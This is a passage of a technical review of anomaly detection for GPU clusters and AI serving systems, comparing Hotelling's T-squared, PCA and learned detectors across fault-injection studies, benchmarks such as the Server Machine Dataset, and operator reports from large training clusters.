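Utilisation can stay high even when a GPU does no useful work. *Operating Multi-Node Full Fine-Tuning on NVIDIA B300* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) describes a training job on 16 GPUs that hung for three hours because one GPU had started to save the model while the other fifteen were still training. Those fifteen showed 100% utilisation throughout. Power fell from 940–1,040 watts per GPU in normal training to about 190 watts. Low power doesn't always indicate a hang, though, because power also fell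 to about 190 watts for up to two minutes whenever the job saved its progress normally.

A chart of power and traffic could well have caught the fault that Scheinert and colleagues injected, provided the GPU normally drew more than 150 watts under that load. An even simpler option is to read the cause directly from a flag that the driver sets when a software power cap is limiting the clock speed (NVIDIA, *NVML API Reference Guide*, 2026). The methods in the experiment had neither power readings nor this flag as input.

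The methods did have latency data for each pod, which makes their failure more surprising. One possible reason is that every request passes through a gateway, so slow answers raise latency there as well as at the faulty worker. Of the six methods examined closely, five often identified the gateway as the source of the fault. Ray, the software that coordinated the workers, also sometimes sent data between pods by a route that bypassed network traffic monitoring.

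Darzi, Pareja and Bharadwaj (2025), in *Host-Side Telemetry for Performance Diagnosis in Cloud and HPC GPU Infrastructure*, had more success with a similar fault. They lowered the power cap of GPUs on a machine with four A100s, which was running a communication benchmark rather than a model. Their system applied a three-sigma rule to latency and compared latency with other metrics, including GPU power. It detected latency spikes within about five seconds and, choosing among four known causes, correctly attributed 81.4% of the throttling faults.

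The three-sigma rule raises an alarm if any reading in a five-second window exceeds the limit, and the system takes 100 readings a second. If latency were Gaussian and independent from one reading to the next, about half of all normal windows would raise an alarm. Darzi and colleagues don't report how often the system raised alarms when no fault was present.

Real throttling can also be much briefer than a one-minute injection. *EROICA* (Guan, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a training job on 2,560 GPUs that took nine seconds per step instead of five. One of the problems was throttling in bursts of 100 microseconds to 10 milliseconds, too short to trigger NVIDIA's built-in alerts. A 10-millisecond burst at half power lowers the average power over one second by only 0.5%, but such bursts can still delay the whole job when all the GPUs wait for the slowest one.

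CPU faults can make GPU metrics misleading in a different way. According to *Measurement-Driven Diagnosis and Mitigation of Host-CPU Co-location Interference in Single-GPU LLM Serving* (2026), when other programs slow the CPU that prepares the batches, fewer or smaller batches reach the GPU. Each kernel may then finish sooner while the service gets slower. An operator who charted kernel times with only an upper limit would miss the slowdown.

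### Noticing a fault is harder than locating it

Scheinert and colleagues gave every method the exact time of the injection, along with five minutes of data from before it and one minute from during it. The experiment therefore did not test whether NSigma could tell that something was wrong, and NSigma's 100% result does not measure false alarms or detection delay.

*BARO* (Pham, Ha and Zhang, 2024) tested both tasks by injecting 100 faults into each of three demonstration web applications, none of which involved AI. As a detector, N-Sigma flagged every faulty period, but only 50% to 56% of its alarms were correct. If each fault came with one normal period for comparison, N-Sigma also flagged 79% to 100% of the normal periods, while BARO's own detector, which looks for joint changes in latency and errors, flagged roughly 45% to 67%.

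Locating the fault also became harder without the injection time. Pham and colleagues scored each method from 0 to 1 by how high it ranked the faulty service. On one of the web shops, N-Sigma scored 0.86 when given the injection time and 0.74 when it used its own alarm time. Its accuracy dropped considerably when the alarm came late, because the data it treated as normal included part of the fault.

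A late alarm leaves faulty data in the baseline, which inflates the standard deviation, as undetected faults do in Phase I data. If there are five minutes of normal data and the alarm comes 30 seconds after the fault begins, a metric that jumped by 10 standard deviations gets a score of only 3.0, and one that jumped by 100 gets 3.2. These scores are so close that ordinary noise could reverse the ranking. BARO's ranking, which uses medians, was much less sensitive to late alarms.

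The constant load also made the test easier. Suppose a worker's processor use has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points under steady traffic. A fault that adds 20 points would then stand 10 standard deviations above the mean. If real traffic raised the standard deviation to 15 points, the same fault would be only 1.3 standard deviations above the mean. The experiment is good evidence that processor, memory and network faults leave clear traces in standard metrics, but those traces would be harder to detect under real traffic.

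Scheinert and colleagues ran one exploratory test in which the system had to notice the fault itself. They injected a processor fault, and simple alert rules raised an alarm. A root cause method then identified the faulty pod, and the system restarted it automatically. This is a single case, but it shows that the full sequence from detection to recovery can work when the fault is large.

### Unveil: detection from the host alone

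Cloud providers often can't look inside their customers' virtual machines. *Seeing is believing* (Chen, Chien and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents Unveil, a detector that uses only measurements from the host machine. Unveil looks for "silent inefficiencies", the paper's term for fail-slow faults with causes such as bad settings. The term doesn't refer to the quality of a model's answers.

Unveil samples about 400 metrics every 100 milliseconds. The researchers started with about 700 and dropped those that closely duplicated others. The software groups the samples into three-second windows, with a new window starting every second, and summarises each metric in each window by features such as its mean, variance and autocorrelation. Three detectors then compare the window with all previous ones:

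- The z-score detector averages how many standard deviations the features lie from their past means.
- The Mahalanobis detector reduces the features to the principal components that hold 95% of the variance, and measures the distance from the centre of the past windows.
- The isolation forest splits the data at random, again and again, and flags windows that end up alone after few splits.

The first two flag a window if its value is above the 99th percentile, and the third is set to treat 1% of windows as abnormal. Unveil raises an alarm when at least two of the three flag the same window. These limits need no Gaussian assumption, but in steady operation each detector should flag about 1% of windows, or 864 a day on every machine. The vote would reduce this to about 26 a day if the three were independent, but it would remove none if they always flagged the same windows.

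To tell useful alarms from the rest, Unveil takes each flagged window and lists the three kinds of metric that moved most, along with which of their features changed. It compares this list, called a fingerprint, with those of known faults. If at least two of the three entries match, it can run a repair script. Chen and colleagues made the first fingerprints by injecting faults on machines with V100 GPUs, then tested them on newer machines with L40S GPUs.

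Unveil detected GPU power limits after 34.8 seconds on average. It took 53.6 seconds to detect that the processor handling network interrupts was too far from the network card, a fault that cut throughput by 32%. It took 164 seconds to detect reduced use of large memory pages, although that fault cut throughput from 184,000 to 112,000 queries a second. These delays are harder to interpret without a false-alarm rate, because a detector that flagged 1% of windows at random would raise its first alarm after 100 seconds on average.

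The researchers also tested Unveil on two large language models in service. With Llama-3.1-70B, they limited the GPUs to 100 watts. Throughput fell by only 7%, but the 95th-percentile time to first token rose 2.3-fold to 857 milliseconds. Unveil identified the fault within 33.6 seconds and ran the script that restored the power. The paper reports a maximum latency reduction of 43.48%, but reversing a 2.3-fold rise would reduce latency by about 57%. The reported figure equals 1/2.3, so it appears to be the share of latency that remained.

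With Qwen3-235B, reducing the number of large memory pages raised the same latency measure 1.7-fold but left throughput unchanged. Unveil detected this fault about 31 seconds after the start. Two other faults, in the placement of processes and of network interrupts, had no measurable effect on either service, and Unveil didn't report them as known faults. It seems reasonable for a monitor to ignore a misconfiguration that slows nothing down. These cases suggest average throughput is a poor metric for detecting a power limit, since the limit more than doubled the wait for a first token but hardly changed throughput.

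### False alarms and the Mahalanobis detector

Of the methods in these experiments, Unveil's Mahalanobis detector is the closest to Hotelling's T-squared on an AI workload. Chen and colleagues report results for each detector on its own. The hit rate in the table is the share of flagged windows that matched the fingerprint of the injected fault. Coverage is the share of all windows with that fingerprint that the detector flagged.

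| Detector | Hit rate | Coverage | Flagged healthy windows that matched a known fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z-score | 6.2% | 81.3% | 3.2% |
| Mahalanobis | 23.4% | 15.6% | 0% |
| Isolation forest | 41.6% | 39.5% | 2.3% |
| Two of three | 40.0% | 51.2% | 0% |

The zeros in the last column mean that no window flagged during a healthy run resembled a known fault, so none would have started a repair script. The detectors could still have raised false alarms, but the paper doesn't give the share of healthy windows that each one flagged. As the researchers acknowledge, the paper also defines the faulty windows by their fingerprints, not by an independent record of when the machine was slow.

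The Mahalanobis detector looks weak here, since it missed more than four fifths of the windows with the right fingerprint. Its results are identical to those for windows that both it and the z-score detector flagged, which suggests that it never flagged a window the z-score detector had not. This is disappointing for a method meant to find unusual combinations of ordinary readings. It was still useful in the vote, because without it only windows flagged by both other detectors would count, and coverage would fall from 51.2% to 39.5%.

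Unveil's use of principal components may be part of the reason. A broken relationship between metrics often appears only in the components with little variance, as the example of power and request rate showed. An SPE chart would monitor those components, but Unveil discards them, and the paper describes no chart of them. Unveil also starts with only five windows of reference data, which can define at most four components for thousands of features. A T-squared chart with a longer Phase I, paired with an SPE chart, might do better, but the experiment didn't include that combination.

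Chen and colleagues also checked whether normal changes of activity, such as a job moving from loading data to computing, caused alarms. Only 1% of the flagged windows overlapped such a change, which suggests that these changes caused few false alarms. The check did not establish what caused the other flagged windows.

Some of the fingerprints are strange. For example, one for GPU power limits includes disk write time, which a power limit has no obvious reason to affect. For misplaced processes, the researchers suggest that pressure spreads from one part of the machine to another. Because there are 400 metrics to choose from, some could also enter a fingerprint by chance, but the fingerprints recurred on machines with a different GPU, where one window was attributed to the wrong fault.

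### Faults present from the start

Unveil needs no record of healthy operation, a property Chen and colleagues consider essential in a cloud with many kinds of machine. It learns what is normal from the running job instead, so, as the researchers acknowledge, it may never detect a fault that is already present in the first windows and stays completely stable.

Suppose a technician mistakenly sets a GPU's power limit to 150 watts before the job starts. The GPU then draws 150 watts from the first window onward. The first alarm might come when someone finds the mistake and raises the limit, because that is the first change in the data.

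This is a serious gap, because configuration mistakes often date from the installation of a machine. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that operators usually set up machines in batches, so one mistake can affect all of them and leave no healthy machine for comparison. They expect many such faults to show up later, when the job first makes heavy use of the affected part, and they suggest testing machines before use to catch the rest. Operators could also find wrong settings without a statistical model by checking them directly, for example by comparing each GPU's power limit with the intended value.

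### Several normal states: the eACGM experiments

A computer that alternates between heavy computing and waiting has more than one normal state, so a single mean and covariance describe its normal behavior poorly. *eACGM* (Xu, Xie and Chen, 2025) therefore fits a Gaussian mixture, which represents normal data as several clusters, each with its own mean and covariance. The system assigns each reading to its most likely cluster and flags the reading if its probability density there is too low. Within one cluster, the density falls as T-squared rises, so this works like a T-squared chart with a separate limit for each state.

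Researchers trained GPT-2, a small, old language model, on 12 GPUs and injected faults at several levels. They added delays to the model's calculations, simulated GPU memory errors and timeouts, made several processes share a GPU, and delayed or dropped network traffic. The data contained more than a million samples, with about five normal samples for each abnormal one.

Accuracy was 85% for communication between GPUs, 74–76% for delays in the software, and 65% for the hardware metrics, which included GPU utilisation, memory and temperature. With five normal samples for every abnormal one, a detector that never raised an alarm would be 83% accurate. Only the communication result exceeds that, by about two percentage points.

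Xu and colleagues also report that the detector caught 60% of faults (its recall) using the hardware metrics. If the five-to-one ratio applies to this test, the detector flagged about a third of all normal samples. The comparison with other methods is hard to interpret for the same reason. A random forest, which learns from labelled examples, scored 64% on the hardware data, but labelling every sample normal would have scored 83% at a five-to-one ratio. Either that test used a different ratio or the researchers hadn't set up the alternatives well.

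Chen and colleagues compared Unveil with eACGM and with Prodigy, an older detector that trains a neural network to reproduce healthy data and flags data the network reproduces poorly. They fine-tuned a small Llama model on two GPUs and introduced a fault by placing a communication process too far from the network card, which lengthened the run by 10.5%. Unveil identified the fault correctly. eACGM's scores were indistinguishable with and without the fault, and more than half of Prodigy's scores on healthy runs were above its alarm threshold.

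The test conditions favoured Unveil. Prodigy learned from a single healthy run, so its threshold probably allowed for too little normal variation. eACGM ran outside the virtual machine, where it couldn't collect most of the software measurements it was designed to use. When the researchers ran it inside, it detected the injected faults. The comparison supports Unveil for cloud providers who can monitor only the host, but it doesn't show that Unveil's statistics are better than a Gaussian mixture on the same data.

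### Injecting wrong answers

All of these faults took resources away from the system or slowed it down. Injecting a fault of a chosen size can show which metrics respond and roughly how quickly, but not how often such faults occur in practice. Researchers also tend to choose faults large enough to have an effect. Scheinert and colleagues, for example, adjusted their faults to the greater capacity of an AI service. They also left out software bugs and misconfigurations.

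None of the experiments deliberately made the model's answers worse to test whether the charts would detect it. This omission matters because bugs that worsen answers are common. Scheinert and colleagues cite a study of 929 bugs in five inference engines, in which more than 35% caused symptoms other than crashes, such as wrong outputs or hangs. *Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes real bugs that lowered the quality of answers in popular serving software without any error message. The paper's tool finds the cause by comparing the faulty software's intermediate results with those of a correct version, and its first diagnosis was right in 80% of cases. Because it examines the model's calculations, it could find a bug that leaves power and latency unchanged, which no chart of those metrics could detect.

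Researchers can already inject such faults. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) describes a tool that flips bits in a GPU's calculations while a language model answers test questions. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) reports experiments that corrupt matrix multiplications during training, at a rate deliberately set higher than that of such errors in large training systems.

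An experimenter could record power, latency and answer length during runs like these and check whether a T-squared or CUSUM chart raises more alarms than usual. Both studies used NVBit, software that inserts extra instructions into the GPU's programs and so changes their timing. The healthy runs would need the same extra instructions, or the chart might detect the injection tool instead of the fault. Loading the wrong version of a model would avoid this problem because it needs no injection tool, and it is also a mistake that an operator could make in practice.

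## Simple statistics against learned detectors on labelled server data

Fault-injection experiments test detectors on faults that researchers chose. Labelled datasets mostly contain recordings of working systems, with labels marking when something was wrong, so they include faults that arose on their own. Many papers report that neural networks beat simple statistics on such data. Much of that lead came from lenient scoring, though some recent networks still do better under stricter rules.

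### The Server Machine Dataset

*Revisiting OmniAnomaly for Anomaly Detection* (Alves, Martins and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail the Server Machine Dataset, one of the most widely used collections. The dataset covers 28 servers at a large internet company for about five weeks. Each server has 38 metrics, including processor load, memory use, disk activity and network traffic, with one reading a minute. Detectors train on the first half of each recording, which researchers assume to be normal. Across all servers, the second halves contain 327 labelled incidents, which last from two minutes to more than two days and take up about 4% of the time. One server has a single incident and another has 30.

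The dataset appeared in 2019 with OmniAnomaly, a neural network that, like Prodigy, flags readings it reproduces poorly. OmniAnomaly's reported F1 score was 0.886, compared with 0.604 to 0.784 for three other networks. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged minutes that belong to an incident, with recall, the share of incident minutes that the detector flags. A perfect detector scores 1, and one with precision or recall near 0 scores close to 0.

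### How point adjustment inflates F1

OmniAnomaly's score relied on a rule called point adjustment. If a detector flags any minute of an incident, the rule counts every minute of that incident as detected. This is partly reasonable, because one alarm is enough to make an operator investigate, but it greatly inflates the scores of detectors that raise alarms at random.

Suppose a test lasts 1,000 minutes and includes one 100-minute incident. A random detector flags 20 scattered minutes, two inside the incident and 18 outside it. A second detector misses the first 40 minutes of the incident, then raises an alarm that continues until 20 minutes after the incident ends.

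| Detector | Precision | Recall | Plain F1 | F1 with point adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10% | 2% | 0.03 | 0.92 |
| Late but useful | 75% | 60% | 0.67 | 0.91 |

With point adjustment, both detectors get credit for all 100 minutes of the incident. The random one then scores higher because it falsely flags 18 minutes instead of 20. Flagging 2% of minutes at random gives an 87% chance of hitting a 100-minute incident at least once. Liu and Paparrizos note in *The Elephant in the Room* that the adjusted score of random guessing approaches 1 as the average incident gets longer. Point adjustment also ignores delay, so an alarm in the last minute of an incident counts as much as one in the first.

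Point adjustment has just as large an effect on real data. *Position: Quo Vadis, Unsupervised Time Series Anomaly Detection?* (2024) reports that random guessing on the Server Machine Dataset scores 0.894 with point adjustment and 0.080 without it. The adjusted score is slightly above the 0.886 that OmniAnomaly's creators originally reported for it, although they reached 0.962 with the best possible threshold.

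### The same servers without the adjustment

*Position* also compares detectors by plain F1. The error left over after principal component analysis (PCA), which an SPE chart plots, scores 0.572 on the Server Machine Dataset. Three neural networks score lower, with GDN at 0.526, TranAD at 0.457 and OmniAnomaly at 0.415.

Alves and colleagues ran OmniAnomaly 100 times on each server and compared it with a PCA method and a much cruder score, the average of all 38 standardised metrics. They used two kinds of threshold. The best threshold gives the highest F1 on the test data, so an operator could not know it in advance. The automatic threshold comes from the largest anomaly scores in the training data.

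| Threshold and scoring | OmniAnomaly | PCA | Average of the metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best, with point adjustment | 0.933 | 0.930 | 0.886 |
| Best, plain F1 | 0.312 | 0.485 | 0.414 |
| Automatic, with point adjustment | 0.746 | 0.594 | 0.567 |
| Automatic, plain F1 | 0.188 | 0.245 | 0.217 |

OmniAnomaly ranks first in both rows with point adjustment but last in both rows without it. It typically flags only about a fifth of an incident's minutes, but point adjustment counts them all as detected. The averages also hide large differences between servers. With the best threshold and plain F1, PCA scores above 0.80 on three servers where OmniAnomaly stays below 0.40.

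These results support simple statistics in general more than they support Hotelling's chart, because the PCA score in this comparison is neither T-squared nor SPE. To calculate the score, the distance from a standardised reading to each component's direction vector is divided by the share of variance that the component explains, and the results are added up. Each direction vector has a length of 1, while a normal reading of 38 standardised metrics has a length of about 6. The distances are therefore close to the length of the reading, and the correlations between metrics have little effect on the score.

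All three methods also raised far too many false alarms with the automatic threshold, which the researchers set to flag about one normal minute in 10,000. The methods' precision and recall, pooled over all the servers, imply that OmniAnomaly flagged nearly 3% of normal minutes, or about 40 minutes a day on each server. PCA flagged about 8%, or almost two hours a day. Normal load had probably changed between the two halves of the recordings, which would affect a T-squared chart in the same way.

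### Whether the benchmarks were any good

If an average of 38 metrics can beat a neural network, the incidents may be too obvious to show which detector is better. Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, had already made a similar criticism of popular datasets from Yahoo, Numenta, NASA and others. They argued that most of the recordings had at least one of four flaws: anomalies that were trivial to find, unrealistically many anomalies, wrong labels, or anomalies that came mostly at the end, so a detector could do well by flagging the last few readings.

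Wu and Keogh offered 250 replacement recordings, each with one metric and one anomaly. Liu and Paparrizos object that many of these anomalies are artificial and that real recordings usually contain several. They also worry less about trivial anomalies, because it is informative when a sophisticated detector misses an easy one.

Liu and Paparrizos's own benchmark, TSB-AD, contains 1,070 recordings from 40 datasets, including 200 with several metrics. Four people checked the labels with the help of detection algorithms, so the labels may favour anomalies that existing methods can find. The main measure, VUS-PR, covers all thresholds and gives partial credit for alarms near the edge of an incident, so it needs neither point adjustment nor a chosen threshold. Liu and Paparrizos tested 40 detectors, 25 of them statistical. Simple methods often did better than advanced networks, but the networks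 looked promising on recordings with several metrics, where a multivariate chart would have to compete with them.

### The reply from deep learning

Park and Kang (2026), in *PaAno*, agree that large neural networks showed no significant advantage over simpler methods under strict scoring. They propose a small network that cuts a recording into short stretches and measures how far each new stretch is from the most similar normal ones. It beat every other method they tested on TSB-AD. PCA came second by VUS-PR on recordings with several metrics.

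PCA compares less well with learned detectors in other results. In *Surprised by Attention* (2026), a neural network called AxonAD scores 0.493 on 180 multivariate recordings from TSB-AD, and OmniAnomaly scores 0.424. PCA scores only 0.277 on the multivariate test in *Just Repair* (2026), which also covers 180 recordings. On recordings with a single metric, however, AxonAD scores 0.134 by a related measure, while a non-neural method called Matrix Profile scores 0.292. Matrix Profile looks for the closest match to each stretch of data and flags stretches that have no close match. AxonAD may benefit from relationships between metrics, a plausible explanation that the paper mentions but does not test. T-squared also uses those relationships, but only the linear ones.

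*Matrix Profile for Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) ranks a version of that method first on multivariate recordings as well, with a score of 0.354 against 0.313 for a convolutional network. But that score is lower than OmniAnomaly's 0.424 in *Surprised by Attention*. The two papers evidently ran the benchmark or averaged the results differently, so small differences between papers mean little.

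In *Have an LLM Write Your Anomaly Detector* (2026), a method based on Mahalanobis distance scores 0.158 on multivariate recordings, while a compact detector written by a language model scores 0.352. This is not a fair test of T-squared, because the method summarises each metric separately, measures the distance between the summaries, and averages the results over the metrics. It does not check whether two metrics still move together. The winning detector is also hard to classify as simple or learned, since it is a short, readable program that an AI system developed.

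No method is best in every case, and *Detect, Explain, Interpret* (2026) reports that several surveys found the same. Still, given the strict comparisons, a new detector for server metrics should at least beat PCA with the same thresholds and scoring. A paper that omits this test gives little reason to prefer its network.

### Limits set before the test

VUS-PR evaluates a detector without setting a limit, but every operator has to set one. Islam and Miranskyy (2026), in *Benchmarking Anomaly Detection Across Heterogeneous Cloud Telemetry Datasets*, chose all limits from training data. They tested four neural networks and an isolation forest, the random-split method that Unveil also uses. Their score is 100 for ideal detection, 0 for a detector that never raises an alarm, and negative when false alarms outweigh detections.

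| Recording | Isolation forest | Four neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Exathlon, application 1 | 98 | −295 to −39 |
| Exathlon, application 9 | 47 | −8,292 to −3,235 |
| Exathlon, application 5 | 0 | 48 to 63 |
| Microsoft, purchase rate | 0 | 44 to 63 |
| IBM, counts of server errors | 0 | 0 |

Exathlon contains about 2,200 metrics from large data-processing jobs with injected faults. For application 9, all four networks scored worse than no monitoring at all. Islam and Miranskyy found that in some applications normal readings moved further from the training data over time, so the networks' errors grew even when nothing was wrong. The networks did better on Microsoft's recordings, which have one metric each. On the IBM data, which came from a live cloud service, no method scored above zero.

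The last step of every detector in this study closely resembles a control chart. The software compares the recent average of the detector's error with a longer-run average and measures the difference in standard deviations. For the best detectors, it set limits equivalent to about 1.5 to 3.2 standard deviations. A neural network can therefore change what an operator charts, but the operator still needs a limit that depends on normal behaviour staying the same.

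Vodafone, a telecommunications company, chose a much simpler rule for its infrastructure in 12 EU countries, which has tens of thousands of virtual machines. Derstepanians, Sahebrao and colleagues describe the rule in *Near Real-Time Anomaly Detection in NFV Infrastructures II*. It predicts each weekday reading from the median at the same time on the previous five weekdays, and predicts Saturday and Sunday readings from those days' own histories. The rule uses logarithms of the readings, partly because network traffic has no upper bound, and this reduced the number of settings from 13 to one.

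The method resembles MASF but uses medians instead of means. The engineers combined four metrics using handwritten formulas that give the most weight to network traffic and processor use, and treat a sudden drop in traffic as especially serious. They report fewer false alarms than with one metric at a time. The formulas come from experience with past incidents, so another operator would probably have to write new ones.

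### T-squared on cloud migration traffic

None of these comparisons tests an ordinary Hotelling T-squared chart on several cloud metrics. Ramya and Thriveni (2026) set out to do so in *A Multivariate Statistical Approach To Network Anomaly Detection In Cloud Data Migration*. They moved data and virtual machines to three clouds and recorded network traffic, disk activity, processor use and memory use for the chart. In the introduction, they promise extensive experiments and a comparison with methods that use one variable at a time.

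The paper's results omit the promised comparison, and the text gives no T-squared values, numerical limit, detection rate or false-alarm rate. One of the clouds had too little bandwidth, and the paper presents healthy and unhealthy readings but doesn't show that T-squared could distinguish them. It also gives two different formulas. One applies to a single reading, as a chart requires, and the other tests the average of the whole period, so it couldn't show when a fault began.

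The healthy readings are strange too. Over 24 hours, memory use rises from 80% to 132%, which is impossible, and in every hour but one it is exactly 60 percentage points higher than processor use. If these 24 pairs of readings serve as a Phase I set with a false-alarm probability of 0.0027, the T-squared limit is about 9.5. The 5 a.m. reading, where the gap is 59 points, has a T-squared of 22, the highest value possible with 24 readings. The 11 p.m. reading, with memory at 132%, has a T-squared of only 2.7.

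The paper appeared in *Genetics and Molecular Research*, whose reviewers may have had little experience of server monitoring. Its experiment provides no evidence for or against T-squared, but the paper does identify a real difficulty with migration. In its example, the same work uses 50% of the network capacity on one machine and 20% on another. Moving a service can therefore make the old mean and covariance useless, in which case the chart needs new Phase I data or a reliable way to convert the old data.

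### Outages at Chameleon

Chameleon is a cloud for computer science research that runs on OpenStack, a widely used open-source cloud platform. In *Lessons Learned from Anomaly Detection in Chameleon Cloud*, Qasim, Hankendi and colleagues collected processor, memory, disk and network metrics for the 65 services that manage Chameleon's site at the University of Chicago. They took 14 events from Chameleon's outage page and used data from each event and the 30 days before it.

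The study tested four neural networks (TranAD, USAD, OmniAnomaly and Prodigy) but no classical charts such as T-squared or CUSUM, so it can't show whether a neural network was necessary. A reading counted as anomalous if the network's error in reproducing it was above the 99th percentile of its training errors, and a service counted as anomalous if enough of its readings during the event were anomalous.

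TranAD trained on three days of data reached a macro F1 of 0.957 when at least 10% of readings had to be anomalous. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for anomalous and healthy services. Training on 30 days of data raised the score only to 0.970 and increased training time from 14 minutes to 125.

However, the test was easy. Only four of the 14 events had any services labelled anomalous, and in two of these the researchers labelled all 65 services anomalous. One was a planned recabling and replacement of network hardware, and the other was a planned software upgrade. Together they account for 130 of the 135 anomalous labels. A rule that flagged every service during those two events and nothing else would have a macro F1 of 0.989, better than TranAD. A T-squared chart might well have done the same, since the upgrade shifted the metrics considerably.

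The labels also depended on the detectors. Qasim and colleagues ran the evaluation on all the services, then checked by hand whether the flagged ones had departed from their normal patterns. A service that no network flagged probably kept a healthy label, so missing it would not have counted against any network. The study also gave each network the start and end of every event, so it did not measure how quickly an alarm would come or how often one would occur in an ordinary week.

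Drift was a problem here as well. A model trained on a month of data from six months earlier often flagged every service. Chameleon is nevertheless adding the detectors to its monitoring, according to its *Detecting the Invisible*.

### Failures that the labels leave out

Three of the Chameleon events were test failures of a kind that users would notice. In two, the system could not reserve a machine, in one case because no public network addresses were free. In the other, it could not upload a file to storage. Resource metrics hardly changed, so the researchers labelled every service as normal. The detectors missed all three failures, and these misses were scored as correct.

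The same would happen if an AI model on one of these servers, such as a chatbot, gave wrong answers for a whole day while processor load, memory use and traffic stayed normal. Labels based on machine incidents would mark that day as healthy. A detector that noticed the problem would then score worse than one that missed it, because its alarm would be counted as false.

These datasets therefore can't show how well any detector, simple or learned, would find silent quality failures or unwanted actions by an agent. A dataset for that purpose would need graded answers or a record of the agent's actions, with the same timestamps as the resource metrics.

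## What operators of large GPU clusters have observed

Operators of large GPU clusters see unplanned faults, and several have published what their monitoring showed. *Minder* (Deng, Shi and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that finds faulty machines at ByteDance, and *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to predict GPU failures there about a day ahead. *Guard* (Liu, Patni and colleagues, 2026) covers the search for slow machines at Amazon. *From Detection to Recovery* (Lablup, 2026) covers the training of one large language model in Korea. *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (Bidollahkhani, Nordsiek and Kunkel, 2026) studies GPUs that suddenly disappear at a computing centre in Göttingen, Germany.

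| Study | Workload | Size | Period | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Training | 4 to over 1,500 machines per job, up to 10,000 GPUs | Nine months | 1 second |
| Lablup | Training | 63 machines, 504 GPUs | 55 days | 30 seconds |
| Liu and colleagues | Training | Thousands of GPUs | Several months | 30–60 seconds |
| Bidollahkhani and colleagues | Scientific computing and AI | 7 machines, 28 GPUs | About 353 days | 10 minutes |
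| Sun and colleagues, live system | AI jobs | Over 10,000 GPUs | One month | 20 minutes between predictions |

None of these studies gives separate results for serving.

### Comparing machines that do the same work

Deng and colleagues describe a training job on 128 machines in which one machine's PCIe link, the internal connection between its devices, slowed down. Data backed up in that machine's network card. Network throughput fell from 6.5 to 4.9 gigabits per second on every machine, because in synchronised training all machines wait for the slowest. The job ran slowly for 40 minutes while engineers from several teams looked for the cause.

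A chart that compared each machine's throughput with its own past would have flagged all 128 machines. But only the faulty machine was sending large numbers of pause packets, which signal other devices to stop sending data, so comparing pause-packet counts across machines would have identified it.

Minder makes this comparison automatically. Large training jobs divide the work so evenly that healthy machines have similar metrics from second to second. Operators therefore don't need to set a fixed normal range for each job, which would be hard. For example, a GPU temperature of 70°C is normal at a clock speed of 1,800 MHz but abnormal at 1,350 MHz.

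For each metric, Minder uses a small neural network to smooth short stretches of data from every machine. It then adds up the distances between each machine's smoothed data and that of all the others, and flags the machine with the largest total if that total stands out enough. It raises an alarm only if the same machine stays flagged for four minutes. It checks the most informative metrics first and stops when it finds a faulty machine.

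The researchers collected 150 faults that engineers had confirmed. They used the first three months of data for training and the rest for testing. Minder's precision was 90.4% and its recall 88.3%. When they replaced the neural network with a method based on Mahalanobis distance, precision fell to 78.8% and recall to 76.7%. This is the closest any of the five studies comes to testing T-squared, although the method first summarises each machine's data by features such as mean, variance and skewness.

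The 3.6-second reaction time reported in the paper for Minder is the computing time for one check. Minder runs about every eight minutes and needs four minutes of abnormal data, so an alarm should come roughly 4 to 12 minutes after a fault begins. Most abnormal patterns lasted more than five minutes before the job stopped, so some alarms would come too late to prevent the stop. Even late alarms would save time, because finding a faulty machine by hand took over half an hour on average and sometimes days.

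No single metric revealed every fault. The table shows how often each group of metrics looked abnormal, for four of the fault types.

| Fault | Processor | GPU | Pause packets | Network throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU memory error | 80% | 66% | 9% | 46% |
| Slow PCIe link | 0% | 8% | 100% | 33% |
| Lost network card | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Error in running GPU software | 62% | 57% | 19% | 33% |

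Processor use can help reveal a fault because a fault often kills the processes on one machine while the others keep running and wait for it. This difference between machines disappears when the waiting machines time out.

Combining all the metrics in a single neural network lowered recall, and adding more GPU metrics raised recall but lowered precision. T-squared has a similar problem when a fault affects only a few of its metrics. An operator would probably do better with several small charts, such as one for the network and one for the GPU, than with a single chart of all the metrics.

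### T-squared on the differences between machines

Peer comparison is much older than GPU clusters. *A Nonparametric Adaptive EWMA Control Chart for Binary Monitoring* (Muritala, Brown and colleagues, 2026) traces it to charts that Boyd proposed in 1950 for factory machines with several filling heads. In 1996, Runger, Alt and Montgomery used principal components to separate shifts in the whole process from deviations in a single head. Later researchers charted the difference between each head and the average of all heads.

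The same calculation works for servers. If xᵢ is the vector of metrics from machine i and x̄ is the average over all machines at that moment, the analyst charts

dᵢ = xᵢ − x̄

The T-squared formula stays the same, but the analyst now has to estimate the mean and covariance from differences recorded during healthy jobs. The analyst can also run a CUSUM on these differences.

In the earlier example of a processor fault, the faulty worker was only 1.3 standard deviations above its own mean under real traffic. If eight workers share nearly all of the variation that real traffic adds, subtracting their average removes that shared variation, and the fault then stands out by about 9.4 standard deviations.

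A single extreme machine pulls the average towards itself and makes healthy machines look abnormal in the other direction, so the median is a safer reference. Healthy machines also differ permanently, for instance because some sit in a warmer part of the room. A CUSUM would eventually raise an alarm for each of them unless the analyst first subtracted each machine's usual difference from the reference, but that correction would hide a machine that had been slow from the start.

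### When peer comparison fails

*SCOUT* (Wang, 2026) compares GPUs that do equivalent work and explains that more than half of the group must be healthy for this to work. With only two machines, a disagreement shows that something is wrong but not which machine is at fault. If every machine slows down together, the comparison does not reveal the slowdown.

Comparing current metrics with past ones can detect a fault that affects every machine at once, such as a faulty software update. *Flare* (2025), a diagnostic system for training on more than a thousand GPUs, compares throughput across training steps for this purpose. An operator can therefore chart the average of all machines over time, alongside each machine's difference from that average. The chart of the average must still account for changing load, because subtracting the average removes shared load changes only from the differences.

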